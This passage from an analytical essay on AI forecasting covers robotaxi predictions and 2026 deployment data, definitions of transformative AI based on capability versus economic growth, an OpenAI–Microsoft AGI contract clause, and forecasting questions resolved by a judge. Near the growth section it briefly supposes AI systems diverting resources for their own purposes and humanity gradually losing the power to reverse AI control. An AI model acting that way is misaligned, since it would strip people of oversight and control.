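| Brooks: not in 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028 | Open | Very likely correct |
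| Brooks: no free choice of stops before 2032 | Missed by about eight years | Open |
| Barnett: Las Vegas by May 2024 | Didn't happen | Didn't happen |
| Metaculus: Waymo in about four states in January 2026 | Correct | Doesn't apply |
| Carmack: Level 5 in major cities by 2030 | Arguably met already | Open |

The results of several of these forecasts depend on how we read them. The result changes most for Brooks, even though he defined his terms most carefully. He distinguished kinds of taxi service by geography and pick-up points, but he didn't specify how much remote help was allowed.

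### Where the cars run in late 2026

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It now operates in 15 American metropolitan areas. Most of the rides may still be in California, where Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to the state regulator. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company's cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

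Tesla started later and is growing fast. Fortune (2026) reported that it had more than 200 robotaxis without safety drivers in September 2026. By November its service ran around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), but its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had human supervisors. Brooks had written in January that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". That judgment already looks too harsh.

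| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Public service without a driver | 15 metropolitan areas | Eight cities in Texas and Florida |
| Distance without a driver or supervisor | 271.3 million miles by June 2026 | Nearly 2 million miles by September 2026 |
| Vehicles registered in Texas, mid-November | 1,321 | 1,507 |
| Freeways | Suspended paid rides in November | Mostly avoids them |

The Texas figures come from Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), which warns that a registered car may not be carrying riders. Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size in each city, so The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) uses Bloomberg's estimates.

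Chinese companies run similar services. Baidu, the largest of them, said in November 2025 that its Apollo Go taxis were giving about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week. Pony.ai and WeRide also carry passengers without a driver in parts of several Chinese cities.

Waymo has had trouble on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that the department blamed repeated entries into active construction zones, and that Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in every market. Similar incidents had happened in May, when Waymo also withdrew from freeways temporarily. Every direct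 road from Oakland to San Francisco crosses a freeway bridge, so the rush-hour taxi ride between the two cities that forecasters considered for January 2024 was still unavailable almost three years later.

Robotaxis are less tested in snow. In January, Brooks noted that Waymo had made no promises about cities with significant snow. By September, Waymo had opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Denver gets regular snow, and this is Waymo's first winter with public riders there.

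### The safety record

Waymo's crash figures are the best evidence that its cars drive well in the places where they operate. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's results for Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while human drivers in the same areas had 3.77. Over the whole distance, the difference comes to about 840 injury crashes:

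(3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 ≈ 841

The improvement was largest at junctions. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, where human drivers would have had about 404.

Waymo made the comparison itself, and it may overstate the benefit because an empty car has nobody inside to get hurt. But that can't explain why injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% lower and those involving cyclists 86% lower, so most of the gain is probably real.

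Tesla's 2 million miles are under 1% of Waymo's total. Human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate would have seven or eight injury crashes over 2 million miles, which is too few to usefully compare the most serious crashes.

### How much human help a driverless car gets

Brooks describes several groups of people who keep Waymo's service running. Customer agents answer riders' calls, and remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power or to turn left when it is stuck turning right. Gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which the car can't do itself.

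A power cut on 20 December 2025 exposed the limits of this system when it put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo paused the service.

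Brooks writes that robotaxis are believed to need help every few miles, but he names no source, and he gives no number of remote staff per car. The number a company needs depends on how often cars ask and how long each answer takes:

staff per car = requests per hour × minutes per request / 60

As an invented example, suppose a car covers 12 miles in an hour, asks for help every five miles, and occupies a worker for half a minute each time. One person could then look after 50 cars. If a power cut makes each car ask every half mile, one person can look after only five. A company could therefore save nearly all the cost of drivers on a normal day and still have too few workers to help its cars in a crisis.

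Whether a ride counts as driverless depends on what somebody wants to know. One worker for 50 cars is close enough to driverless for a study of taxi drivers' jobs. But even rare requests for help matter in a study of whether software can handle every situation on the road, since they may come when driving is hardest.

Question writers have handled remote human help inconsistently. Manifold's *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi* excludes any "remote human driver", which may or may not cover someone who only gives advice. Manifold's *In what year will Tesla's robotaxi become commercially operational in the US?* requires a car that drives "without any humans in the chain". In January 2026 the market's creator explained that this meant no safety driver in the vehicle. Traders who had taken the original words literally were forecasting something much harder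 to achieve.

### General driving skill, safety, jobs and private cars

People wanted different things from self-driving cars, and a geofenced taxi service is much better evidence about some of them than about others.

It is fairly weak evidence of general driving skill. Someone who drives well in Phoenix can usually manage in a strange town in the rain, but AI systems have uneven abilities, so the same inference is unsafe for them. Brooks says a Waymo on his steep street tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck that had a long load sticking out of the back. He stood in front of the car to stop it. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned around, and he suspects that a remote worker eventually told the car to do so. One anecdote can't outweigh 271 million miles of data, but here, as in the construction zones and the power cut, Waymo's cars struggled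 with unusual situations on mapped roads.

Waymo's results suggest that roads would be much safer if cars like its own did most of the driving in the same places. But Waymo adds only about 50 million miles a quarter, while Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. Its share is less than 0.01% of the total, far too small to have a noticeable effect on national road deaths.

Fears about job losses were mostly about truck drivers. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, recalls that in 2018 people thought truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. Long-distance truckers spend most of their time on freeways, and Waymo has now had to take its taxis off freeways twice. The growth in paid rides suggests more of a threat to taxi drivers in the cities with robotaxis, though the companies also need people to clean, charge, rescue and advise the cars.

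A private car that needs no driver is almost on sale, in a form few people had in mind. Tesla has invited selected customers to buy its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) gives the price as $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 monthly subscription. Tesla plans to make the first deliveries in December, in Texas cities where its robotaxis already run. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) had argued in October that buyers wouldn't be able to use the car at all.

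Owners of ordinary Teslas may be able to travel without supervising the car from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the robotaxi zones, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Somebody could therefore own a self-driving car and still have to supervise it on a trip to the next state. Forecasters in 2017 rarely distinguished between a car that drives itself in some places and one that drives itself anywhere, because they expected both to arrive at the same time.

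### Whether expansion leads to driving anywhere

Optimists can point out that a Level 4 service with a large enough area is nearly as good as Level 5, and Waymo's area is growing quickly. Waymo went from five cities at the start of 2026 to 15 metropolitan areas by October, while Brooks had expected ten by the end of the year. He called his 50-city prediction early because he thought Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027, from ten to 50. From 15, it needs to grow only 3.3 times, and it tripled in 2026. His prediction will probably still hold, but it is much less safe than he believed. The result could also depend on how cities are counted, since one metropolitan area can contain several of the 100 biggest cities. The Phoenix area, for example, includes Mesa and Chandler, which are both on that list.

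Existing areas are growing too. Waymo opened in San Diego in September with about 50 square miles (UA.News, *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*) and extended the service north to La Jolla less than two months later. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the extension was part of an expansion across five cities within a week.

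Sceptics reply that a bigger map reflects a company's preparation and doesn't show how well its software would drive in a place nobody has prepared. Waymo still sends human drivers to map a new city before starting service there, and plans to do the same in Madrid, where it hopes to start in 2027. If staff also adjust the software for each city and respond to the cars' requests for help once service starts, the service could expand for years while the software barely improved at driving in new places.

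The construction zones are the sceptics' best evidence. Roadworks can appear overnight, so a car has to recognise them without help from a map. Waymo's cars failed to do this in May, returned to the freeways, and failed again in November. Tesla's caution also supports the sceptics. In 2019 Musk promised cars that needed no attention, but the company still keeps its taxis inside zones and mostly on slower roads.

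It would be easier to settle the argument if we knew how much work each new city takes before service starts and how often cars there need remote help afterwards. If both fall steadily, the software is learning to drive in general. Waymo's pace in 2026 suggests that the work per city is falling, unless the company hired many more people. The frequency of remote help is harder to judge because companies don't publicize it.

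Robotaxis will probably reach most large American cities well before any car reaches Level 5. The difference will hardly matter to a passenger who never leaves the city, but it will matter to someone who wants a single car for every journey and to anyone who treats self-driving as a test of whether AI can handle any situation it encounters.

Some newer Metaculus questions avoid the problem by measuring how far the service has spread. One is about whether Tesla will be the first company with a million cars that can drive themselves at Level 4 on over 90% of public roads in the contiguous United States by 2037. Forecasters gave this a 66% chance in September 2025. Another, which appears beside *When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users?* (isinlorcasens, 2020), is about the share of Americans with access to Level 4 or Level 5 driving. Its 12 forecasters expected 5% by October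 2028, 10% by December 2030 and 20% by May 2034. That is very few forecasters, but readers can follow these numbers from year to year without first deciding what counts as a self-driving car.

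## Transformative AI defined by what systems can do and by what the economy does

Economic growth is another number that readers can follow from year to year, and it is central to many forecasts of "transformative AI", which means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some forecasters judge whether AI meets this definition by what the systems can do, and others by what the economy does once people use them. AI could have the required abilities for decades before growth rose enough to meet an economic condition, and growth might never rise that much.

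### Karnofsky's two definitions

The comparison comes from Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since become Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a term that left aside whether a machine was conscious or resembled a human mind. His first definition is the comparison itself, which he called rough. His second is more detailed, and an AI can satisfy it in any of three ways:

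- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that later gets the main credit for a transition as large as the industrial revolution.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives a transition of that size.

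The condition on jobs and wages is the only one that forecasters could check without waiting for historians to agree that a transition had happened. It also depends only on what an AI can do, so an AI could meet it even if every employer kept its staff.

Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought an AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. He also meant "transformative AI" to be a less demanding term than "artificial general intelligence", so a system that greatly accelerated science could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years (by 2036).

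Muehlhauser (2019) writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition underestimated how large a change it describes. They had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history and found that the change following the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death or the two world wars.

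It is still hard to say what would count as comparable to the industrial revolution. By one set of estimates, the world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840, and about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Going by the size of the change alone, one could argue that ordinary software has already helped cause a larger transition than the industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that people use "transformative AI" loosely and proposes three grades, the highest of which is "radically transformative".

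People have also changed the definition while repeating it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) credits Karnofsky with a definition in which the transition is much faster than the earlier revolutions. Neither of his 2016 definitions includes a time limit, so a transformation that took a century could satisfy his wording but not Stanford's.

### Growth ten times as fast

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effect on growth in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. As she explained in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, it makes the economy grow ten times as fast. The world economy would double every two and a half years instead of roughly every 25, growing about 32% a year instead of 2.8%. The factor of ten comes from the industrial revolution. In Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra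 on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she put growth at about 0.1% a year before the revolution and about 1% afterwards.

Her report assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, so its definition depends on what the software can do, even though it is stated in terms of economic growth. If every government banned the software on the day it appeared, the software would still count as transformative AI, but it would not add to growth.

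Cotra's forecast was further removed from growth. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a single model that could transform the economy if people deployed many copies of it, then forecast when somebody could afford that much. Her estimates of the computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She noted that transformative AI could come sooner if several specialised models were enough, or later if developers had the computers but lacked the data. Sarma and colleagues warn more generally that, although outsiders can observe computing power fairly easily, the same amount doesn't always produce the same abilities.

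Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, has used both kinds of definition. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. In his 2023 report on "takeoff speeds", he instead asks how long AI would take to go from being able to readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to 100%. A task counts once organisations would find it profitable to hand it to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year, even if they haven't made them yet.

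Forecasting questions about growth usually omit these assumptions and are resolved by the statistics alone. Common thresholds are 15% a year, at which the economy doubles in about five years, and 30%, at which it doubles in about 2.6. Anyone can check the answer, but it depends on everything that affects growth, including whether people are allowed to use the AI.

### Capability, deployment and social change

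Sarma and colleagues' report for RAND separates three stages that forecasters often confuse. The first is capability existence, when a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is operational deployment, when organisations build it into widely used products or their own work. The third is the onset of societal transformation, when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries on a large scale.

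| Stage | Definitions and measures |
|---|---|
| Capability existence | Karnofsky's condition on jobs and wages; Davidson's share of cognitive tasks; Cotra's tenfold growth, since it assumes that people use the AI |
| Operational deployment | Share of firms using AI; AI companies' revenue |
| Societal transformation | Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution; world growth above 15% or 30% a year |

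Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage, while economists mostly forecast the last. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right.

But the stages don't explain every odd combination of forecasts. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra described a panel whose members expected AI to match the best human experts at everything within five years, but also expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When she asked some of them about this, they fell back on a weaker meaning of AGI and suggested that it more or less existed already. They had agreed to a strong definition without using it, and had not been forecasting a long delay between capability and its effects.

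### When half of all tasks cost nothing

Even if everybody adopts AI at once, growth may be modest because some tasks still need people. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks, measured by the hours people now spend on them, at negligible cost. No business can produce anything unless people still do the other half.

In the strictest version, each unit of output needs fixed amounts of both kinds of work. Free machine labour then adds nothing at first, because the human tasks still limit production. Once every worker has moved to those tasks, twice as many people are doing them and output doubles. It can't go any higher, however good the AI becomes at its own half:

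greatest possible output = 1 / (1 − share of tasks automated)

Automating 90% of tasks would allow a tenfold increase and automating 99% would allow a hundredfold increase, so the last few tasks to be automated matter far more than the first few.

Businesses can usually make up for some scarce work with plentiful work. An architect can't replace a site visit with a thousand free drawings, but better drawings may mean fewer visits. Economists describe this flexibility with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At zero there is no flexibility. Anywhere below one, output still has a ceiling, and when AI does half of the tasks the ceiling is:

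greatest possible output = 2^(1 / (1 − σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers stay in their old tasks | Output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Two economists who agreed on exactly which tasks AI could do might therefore disagree about whether output would double or rise sixteenfold. The calculation also leaves out buildings and equipment, and output could not rise this much without more of them.

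The growth rate depends on how long the change takes. Suppose AI doubles output, on top of ordinary growth of 3% a year. If the gain arrives evenly over 20 years, total growth is under 7% a year. To reach 15% a year, the gain has to arrive in a little over six years, and to reach 30%, in three. An AI that did half of the world's work could therefore fail to meet either growth threshold. It would meet Karnofsky's condition on wages if the tasks it automated accounted for slightly more than half of all wages, but the world economy already doubles every 25 years without it.

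Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the general argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Benjamin Jones nevertheless found Davidson's report on explosive growth balanced in its use of history and economic theory when he later reviewed it in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*.

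People who expect explosive growth reply that AI won't stop at half. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'* sets out the disagreement. On the slower view, new technologies have kept growth going without speeding it up, and everything turns out harder than people expect. On the faster view, today's growth of about 2% would have been extraordinary in 3000 BC. Growth accelerated in the past because more people had more ideas, which supported more people. If AI can do both the thinking and the physical work needed to make more AI, that loop could start again and run much faster.

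The bottleneck example assumes that half of the tasks stay out of reach, so it doesn't refute the faster view. AI that sped up research might also find ways to make the remaining human tasks more productive, which would raise the ceiling. The example still shows that 30% annual growth requires much more than AI that is extremely good at office work.

### Other reasons growth and capability can differ

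Adoption can take decades. According to Sarma and colleagues, productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. They also give reasons to expect AI to spread faster. Companies can deliver software over the internet almost instantly, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help organisations adopt it.

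Regulation can keep a working technology out of use. For example, a rule that a licensed doctor must sign every prescription would limit how much of the work an AI could take over, even if the AI made fewer mistakes than the doctor.

National accounts also miss some of what AI produces. If someone who used to pay a lawyer $300 for a simple contract gets an equally good one from a chatbot she already subscribes to, she is better off, but measured output of legal services falls unless statisticians treat the two contracts as the same product at different prices. The economist Anton Korinek raised a deeper problem in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of research on the growth of world output. He began by asking "growth in what?" and pointed out that economists had defined gross domestic product (GDP) from a human-centred perspective. If AI systems came to use most of the world's resources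 for their own purposes, GDP might be a poor record of what was happening.

The opposite error is also possible, because growth can speed up without transformative AI. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022, mostly because of offshore oil. The whole world can't grow this way, but it can grow quickly while recovering from a disaster. If a war or pandemic cut world output by a little over 13%, a full recovery the next year would count as 15% growth, and recovery from a 23% fall would count as 30%. Question writers could exclude these rebounds by measuring growth from the previous peak. Spending on data centres also counts towards GDP while companies build them, whether or not the AI they run turns out to be useful.

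### Firms, earnings and revenue in 2026

Measures of AI capability, adoption and profit moved at very different speeds in 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) to 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question each time. At that pace, adoption would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms.

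McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of firms in the survey reported any effect on earnings before interest and tax, the same share as the year before.

AI companies' own revenue grew rapidly over the same period. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion by the end of July.

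These figures are compatible, partly because the surveys count firms while the revenue figures measure spending. A firm that once used AI to draft emails and now uses it for most of its programming counts as one user in the Census figures both times. McKinsey's 37% has the same limitation, because a firm whose gain grew from 0.1% of earnings to 10% would still count once. Firms can also become more productive without earning more, if competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. And a customer's spending on AI adds to the seller's revenue even though the customer may have to spend years reorganising before the purchase pays off.

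The flat 37% is still evidence that AI was not already transforming most businesses in 2026. If it had been, we would expect at least some of the other 63% to notice. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is about 0.1% of world output, so even tripling it in a year has little direct effect on world growth.

### Revenue as a measure of capability

When AI earned very little revenue, people argued about whether revenue was evidence of capability. Cotra (2021), in the question-and-answer thread *AMA*, treated the low revenue as a reason to doubt that transformative AI could arrive within a few years. Cotra reasoned that if slightly larger models were about to transform the economy, existing ones should already be making more money. One participant replied that productivity often stagnates before a new general-purpose technology pays off. Another cited the writer Gwern, who had blamed a shortage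 of programmers able to apply AI. Cotra answered that if the available applications had been hugely profitable, more programmers would have moved into building them. Gwern then joined the thread and mostly agreed, but argued that organisations were too rigid to use existing AI, and that automating one task gains little when few of the surrounding tasks are automated. Cotra accepted that this explained much of the low revenue.

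Transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2025, so Cotra's inference was correct for the period she was asked about. But low revenue in 2021 was a poor predictor of revenue growth over the next five years.

The AI Futures Project now uses revenue to forecast its "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would value above its human programmers. The group fits a curve linking capability to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. It leaves out chip makers such as Nvidia. So far, revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index:

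revenue later = revenue now × 10^(points gained / 15)

The group then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder, and works out when capability will reach the matching level. Linking revenue to capability, not just to dates, lets the forecast change if data-centre construction slows or AI speeds up its own development.

If an automated coder corresponded to annual revenue of $1 trillion (an invented figure), Anthropic's revenue would have to rise about 15-fold from $65 billion. That would take a rise of roughly 18 points on the index, or a little over 14 months at 15 points a year. The group expects revenue growth to slow from its recent tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. At sixfold growth, reaching $1 trillion would take about 18 months, and reaching $3 trillion would take about 26.

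Tenfold annual growth can't continue for long. From $65 billion, it would reach $65 trillion in three years, more than half of today's world output. Either this growth slows well before then, or the world economy starts to grow explosively.

Revenue has the advantage that a developer can't raise it just by training a model on a test, because customers are spending their own money. But the method assumes that each gain in capability brings the same proportional increase in revenue, which may not hold. The group acknowledges that revenue also depends on a company's profit margins and on how much of its computing power it uses to serve customers. A price war could cut revenue while models improved. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would earn nothing from it directly, even though an automated coder might first appear this way. In the bottleneck example, AI does half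 of the world's work for almost nothing, so its makers might have little revenue.

Kokotajlo, the group's leader, was struck that the methods based on revenue, coding speed and time horizons gave nearly the same date in mid-2026. The agreement only modestly supports the forecast, because the same few people chose the assumptions for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

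### A definition of AGI in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a practical reason to define AGI in financial terms. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights didn't cover AGI, so whoever decided that AGI had arrived could decide when Microsoft would lose access to new models.

The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

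This is a very poor definition of general intelligence. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, while a machine that could do any job might never make that much if rivals sold equally good machines at cost. But the clause was a reasonable way to protect an investor. Microsoft wanted a return before it lost access, and the threshold measured that return. "AGI" was the name of a contractual event, and it would have misled people about machines only if they hadn't read the terms.

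The companies replaced this arrangement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products, including models built after AGI, would run until 2032. The test for AGI changed from profits to expert opinion, but the announcement didn't include a definition for the panel to apply.

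Under the terms the companies announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Microsoft keeps its licence to the models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The companies never settled what AGI is, and making the payments independent of it was probably more sensible than trying to define it.

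### Growth as a measure and as a warning

Economists have good reasons to prefer growth to tests of ability as a measure of transformative AI. The figures come from statistical agencies, which have no commercial stake in AI, and nobody can train a model to raise world output without producing something that people buy. Growth also automatically reflects every bottleneck. If AI does nine steps of a process very well but fails at the tenth, a benchmark may cover only the nine, while output depends on all ten. Growth records go back far enough for economists to compare AI with steam and electricity, which they can't do with AI benchmarks.

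Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument that the effects of AI will come slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguished between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and the much slower change in how people and organisations work. Factories gained little from electricity when they only replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came when owners redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors and trained workers to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar reorganisation, with the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If they are right, capability forecasts greatly overstate how soon most people's lives will change.

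Rapid revenue growth is some evidence against them, since customers evidently found uses for AI quickly, but McKinsey's flat 37% supports them, because many firms have bought AI without yet changing enough to profit from it. Their argument seems strongest for large organisations with old procedures and weaker for AI companies, whose researchers can use a new model the day it is finished.

AI could become dangerous quickly even if the economy responds slowly. Sarma and colleagues point out that a dangerous ability can matter before it is widely used, so they recommend basing safety measures on AI's capabilities, and employment and education policies on economic data. A single group using AI to help design a pathogen could kill a great many people even if the technology had not spread to 22% of firms, and the deaths would reduce measured output.

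Growth figures also arrive late. Suppose the world economy starts growing at 30% a year, and statisticians publish the first year's figure six months after the year ends. By then the economy is about 48% larger than when the acceleration began. People who waited for the figure before acting would have lost 18 months, during which AI companies might have trained several new generations of models.

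Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest triggers that could come earlier, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Both would be harder to verify than GDP, and companies would have to share data they now mostly keep private.

Some transformations might never meet a growth threshold. Suppose people gradually hand control of companies and governments to AI over 150 years, while the economy grows by only 1% a year. Output would rise less than fivefold, and no single year would look unusual. By the end, humans might have lost the power to reverse the change, the outcome that many people who worry about transformative AI most want to avoid.

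## Forecasting the announcement, the judge or the panel

Questions about economic growth resolve using figures that statistical agencies publish whatever anyone thinks of AI. Other questions about AI resolve only when a philosopher, a panel of experts, a company or the committee in charge of a bet gives an opinion or makes a claim. This lets a platform ask about general intelligence without listing tests for it, but forecasters have to predict what these people will say as well as what AI will be able to do.

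### Three things that have to happen

For such a question to resolve yes, someone usually has to build the system, someone has to test or announce it, and the judge has to accept that it counts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will exist by 2035. If it exists, she gives a 60% chance that its developer will have shown it in public by then, since a company might prefer to keep it for its own research. If the developer does show it, she gives an 80% chance that the judge will agree that it is AGI. With these invented numbers, the chance of a yes is:

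0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.38

A reader who sees 38% under a title about AGI would conclude that AGI probably won't exist by 2035, even though the forecaster thinks it very likely will.

The opposite error happens when companies can claim AGI without having it. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2035 is 10%, and the rules accept any official announcement. A developer that had AGI would announce it 60% of the time. If nobody had it, some company would still claim it 40% of the time, perhaps to attract investors. The chance that the question resolves yes is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 42%.

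| | Reluctant developer, strict judge | Eager companies, no judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI exists | 80% | 10% |
| Forecast for the question | 38% | 42% |
| Chance that AGI exists after a yes | 100% | 14% |
| Chance that AGI exists after a no | 68% | 7% |

The two forecasts are almost the same, but AGI is eight times as likely in one case as in the other.

Anyone who wants a good score has to do this arithmetic. In the first case, the forecaster can expect a Brier score of about 0.24 if she enters 38%, and a much worse 0.41 if she enters 80%, her probability for AGI itself. Scoring therefore rewards her for studying companies' publicity and the judge's habits. Readers could divide the 38% by 0.6 and 0.8 to recover her belief about AGI, but forecasters rarely publish those two probabilities. Changes in the forecast are just as hard to interpret. If she raised her probability that the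 developer would go public from 60% to 75%, her forecast would rise to 48% even if her view of AI stayed the same.

### Would Nick Bostrom agree?

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher best known for *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists one question from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) as "Nick Bostrom Affirms Existence of AGI". Forecasters gave the chance that this would happen by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

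The tournament's organisers also asked when a single system would first meet four written conditions. Three matched Barnett's "general AI" question (the two-hour Turing test, the knowledge test and the APPS problems), and the fourth used the game Montezuma's Revenge in place of his model car. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked directly for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly.

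| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Year when the Bostrom forecast reaches 50%, on a straight line | 2077 | 2056 | 2055 |
| First system to meet the four conditions | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| AGI by 2070, asked directly | 13% | 25% | 20% |

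Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so their column is weak evidence.

The Bostrom dates are later than the four-condition dates by about ten years among experts and by 17 years among superforecasters. Hadshar infers that superforecasters saw the four conditions as a lower bar. They may instead have allowed time for Bostrom to be convinced, as recommended in the three-part calculation.

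The follow-up survey makes this second explanation less likely to matter much. It had no judge, and superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, compared with 42% from a straight line through their Bostrom forecasts. If they had been worried about a reluctant judge, removing him should have raised their forecast. They probably expected Bostrom to accept something well short of cheap AI that could replace all workers.

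The comparison is imperfect, though, because the survey didn't reward accuracy, included many more superforecasters, and was running when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the answers also conflict. The survey defined "transformative AI" as a year in which world output grew by more than 15%. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but only a 3% chance of the same growth by 2100. Among AI experts, the figures were 15% and 5%. Evidently, many people were responding more to the term "transformative AI" than to its definition.

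### What the teams talked about

Each tournament team wrote up the arguments behind its forecasts, and Hadshar quotes about 17 passages on the Bostrom question. Nearly all are about AI itself, including whether larger models will keep improving, whether training data will run out, and whether wars will speed up or slow down research. One passage includes "Nick Bostrom Convincing" in a list of possible obstacles. Another mentions Bostrom only for his argument that we may be living in a simulation, whose operators might not let us build AGI. None discusses how strict he would be. Hadshar chose the passages to illustrate arguments about timelines, so the full write-ups may say more about him.

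The numbers are also evidence that forecasters weren't thinking about Bostrom. He turns 77 in 2050 and would be 127 in 2100, yet superforecasters put 54 percentage points of probability on his affirming AGI between those years. Some may have expected someone to stand in for him, or AI to extend his life, but they were more likely just forecasting AGI.

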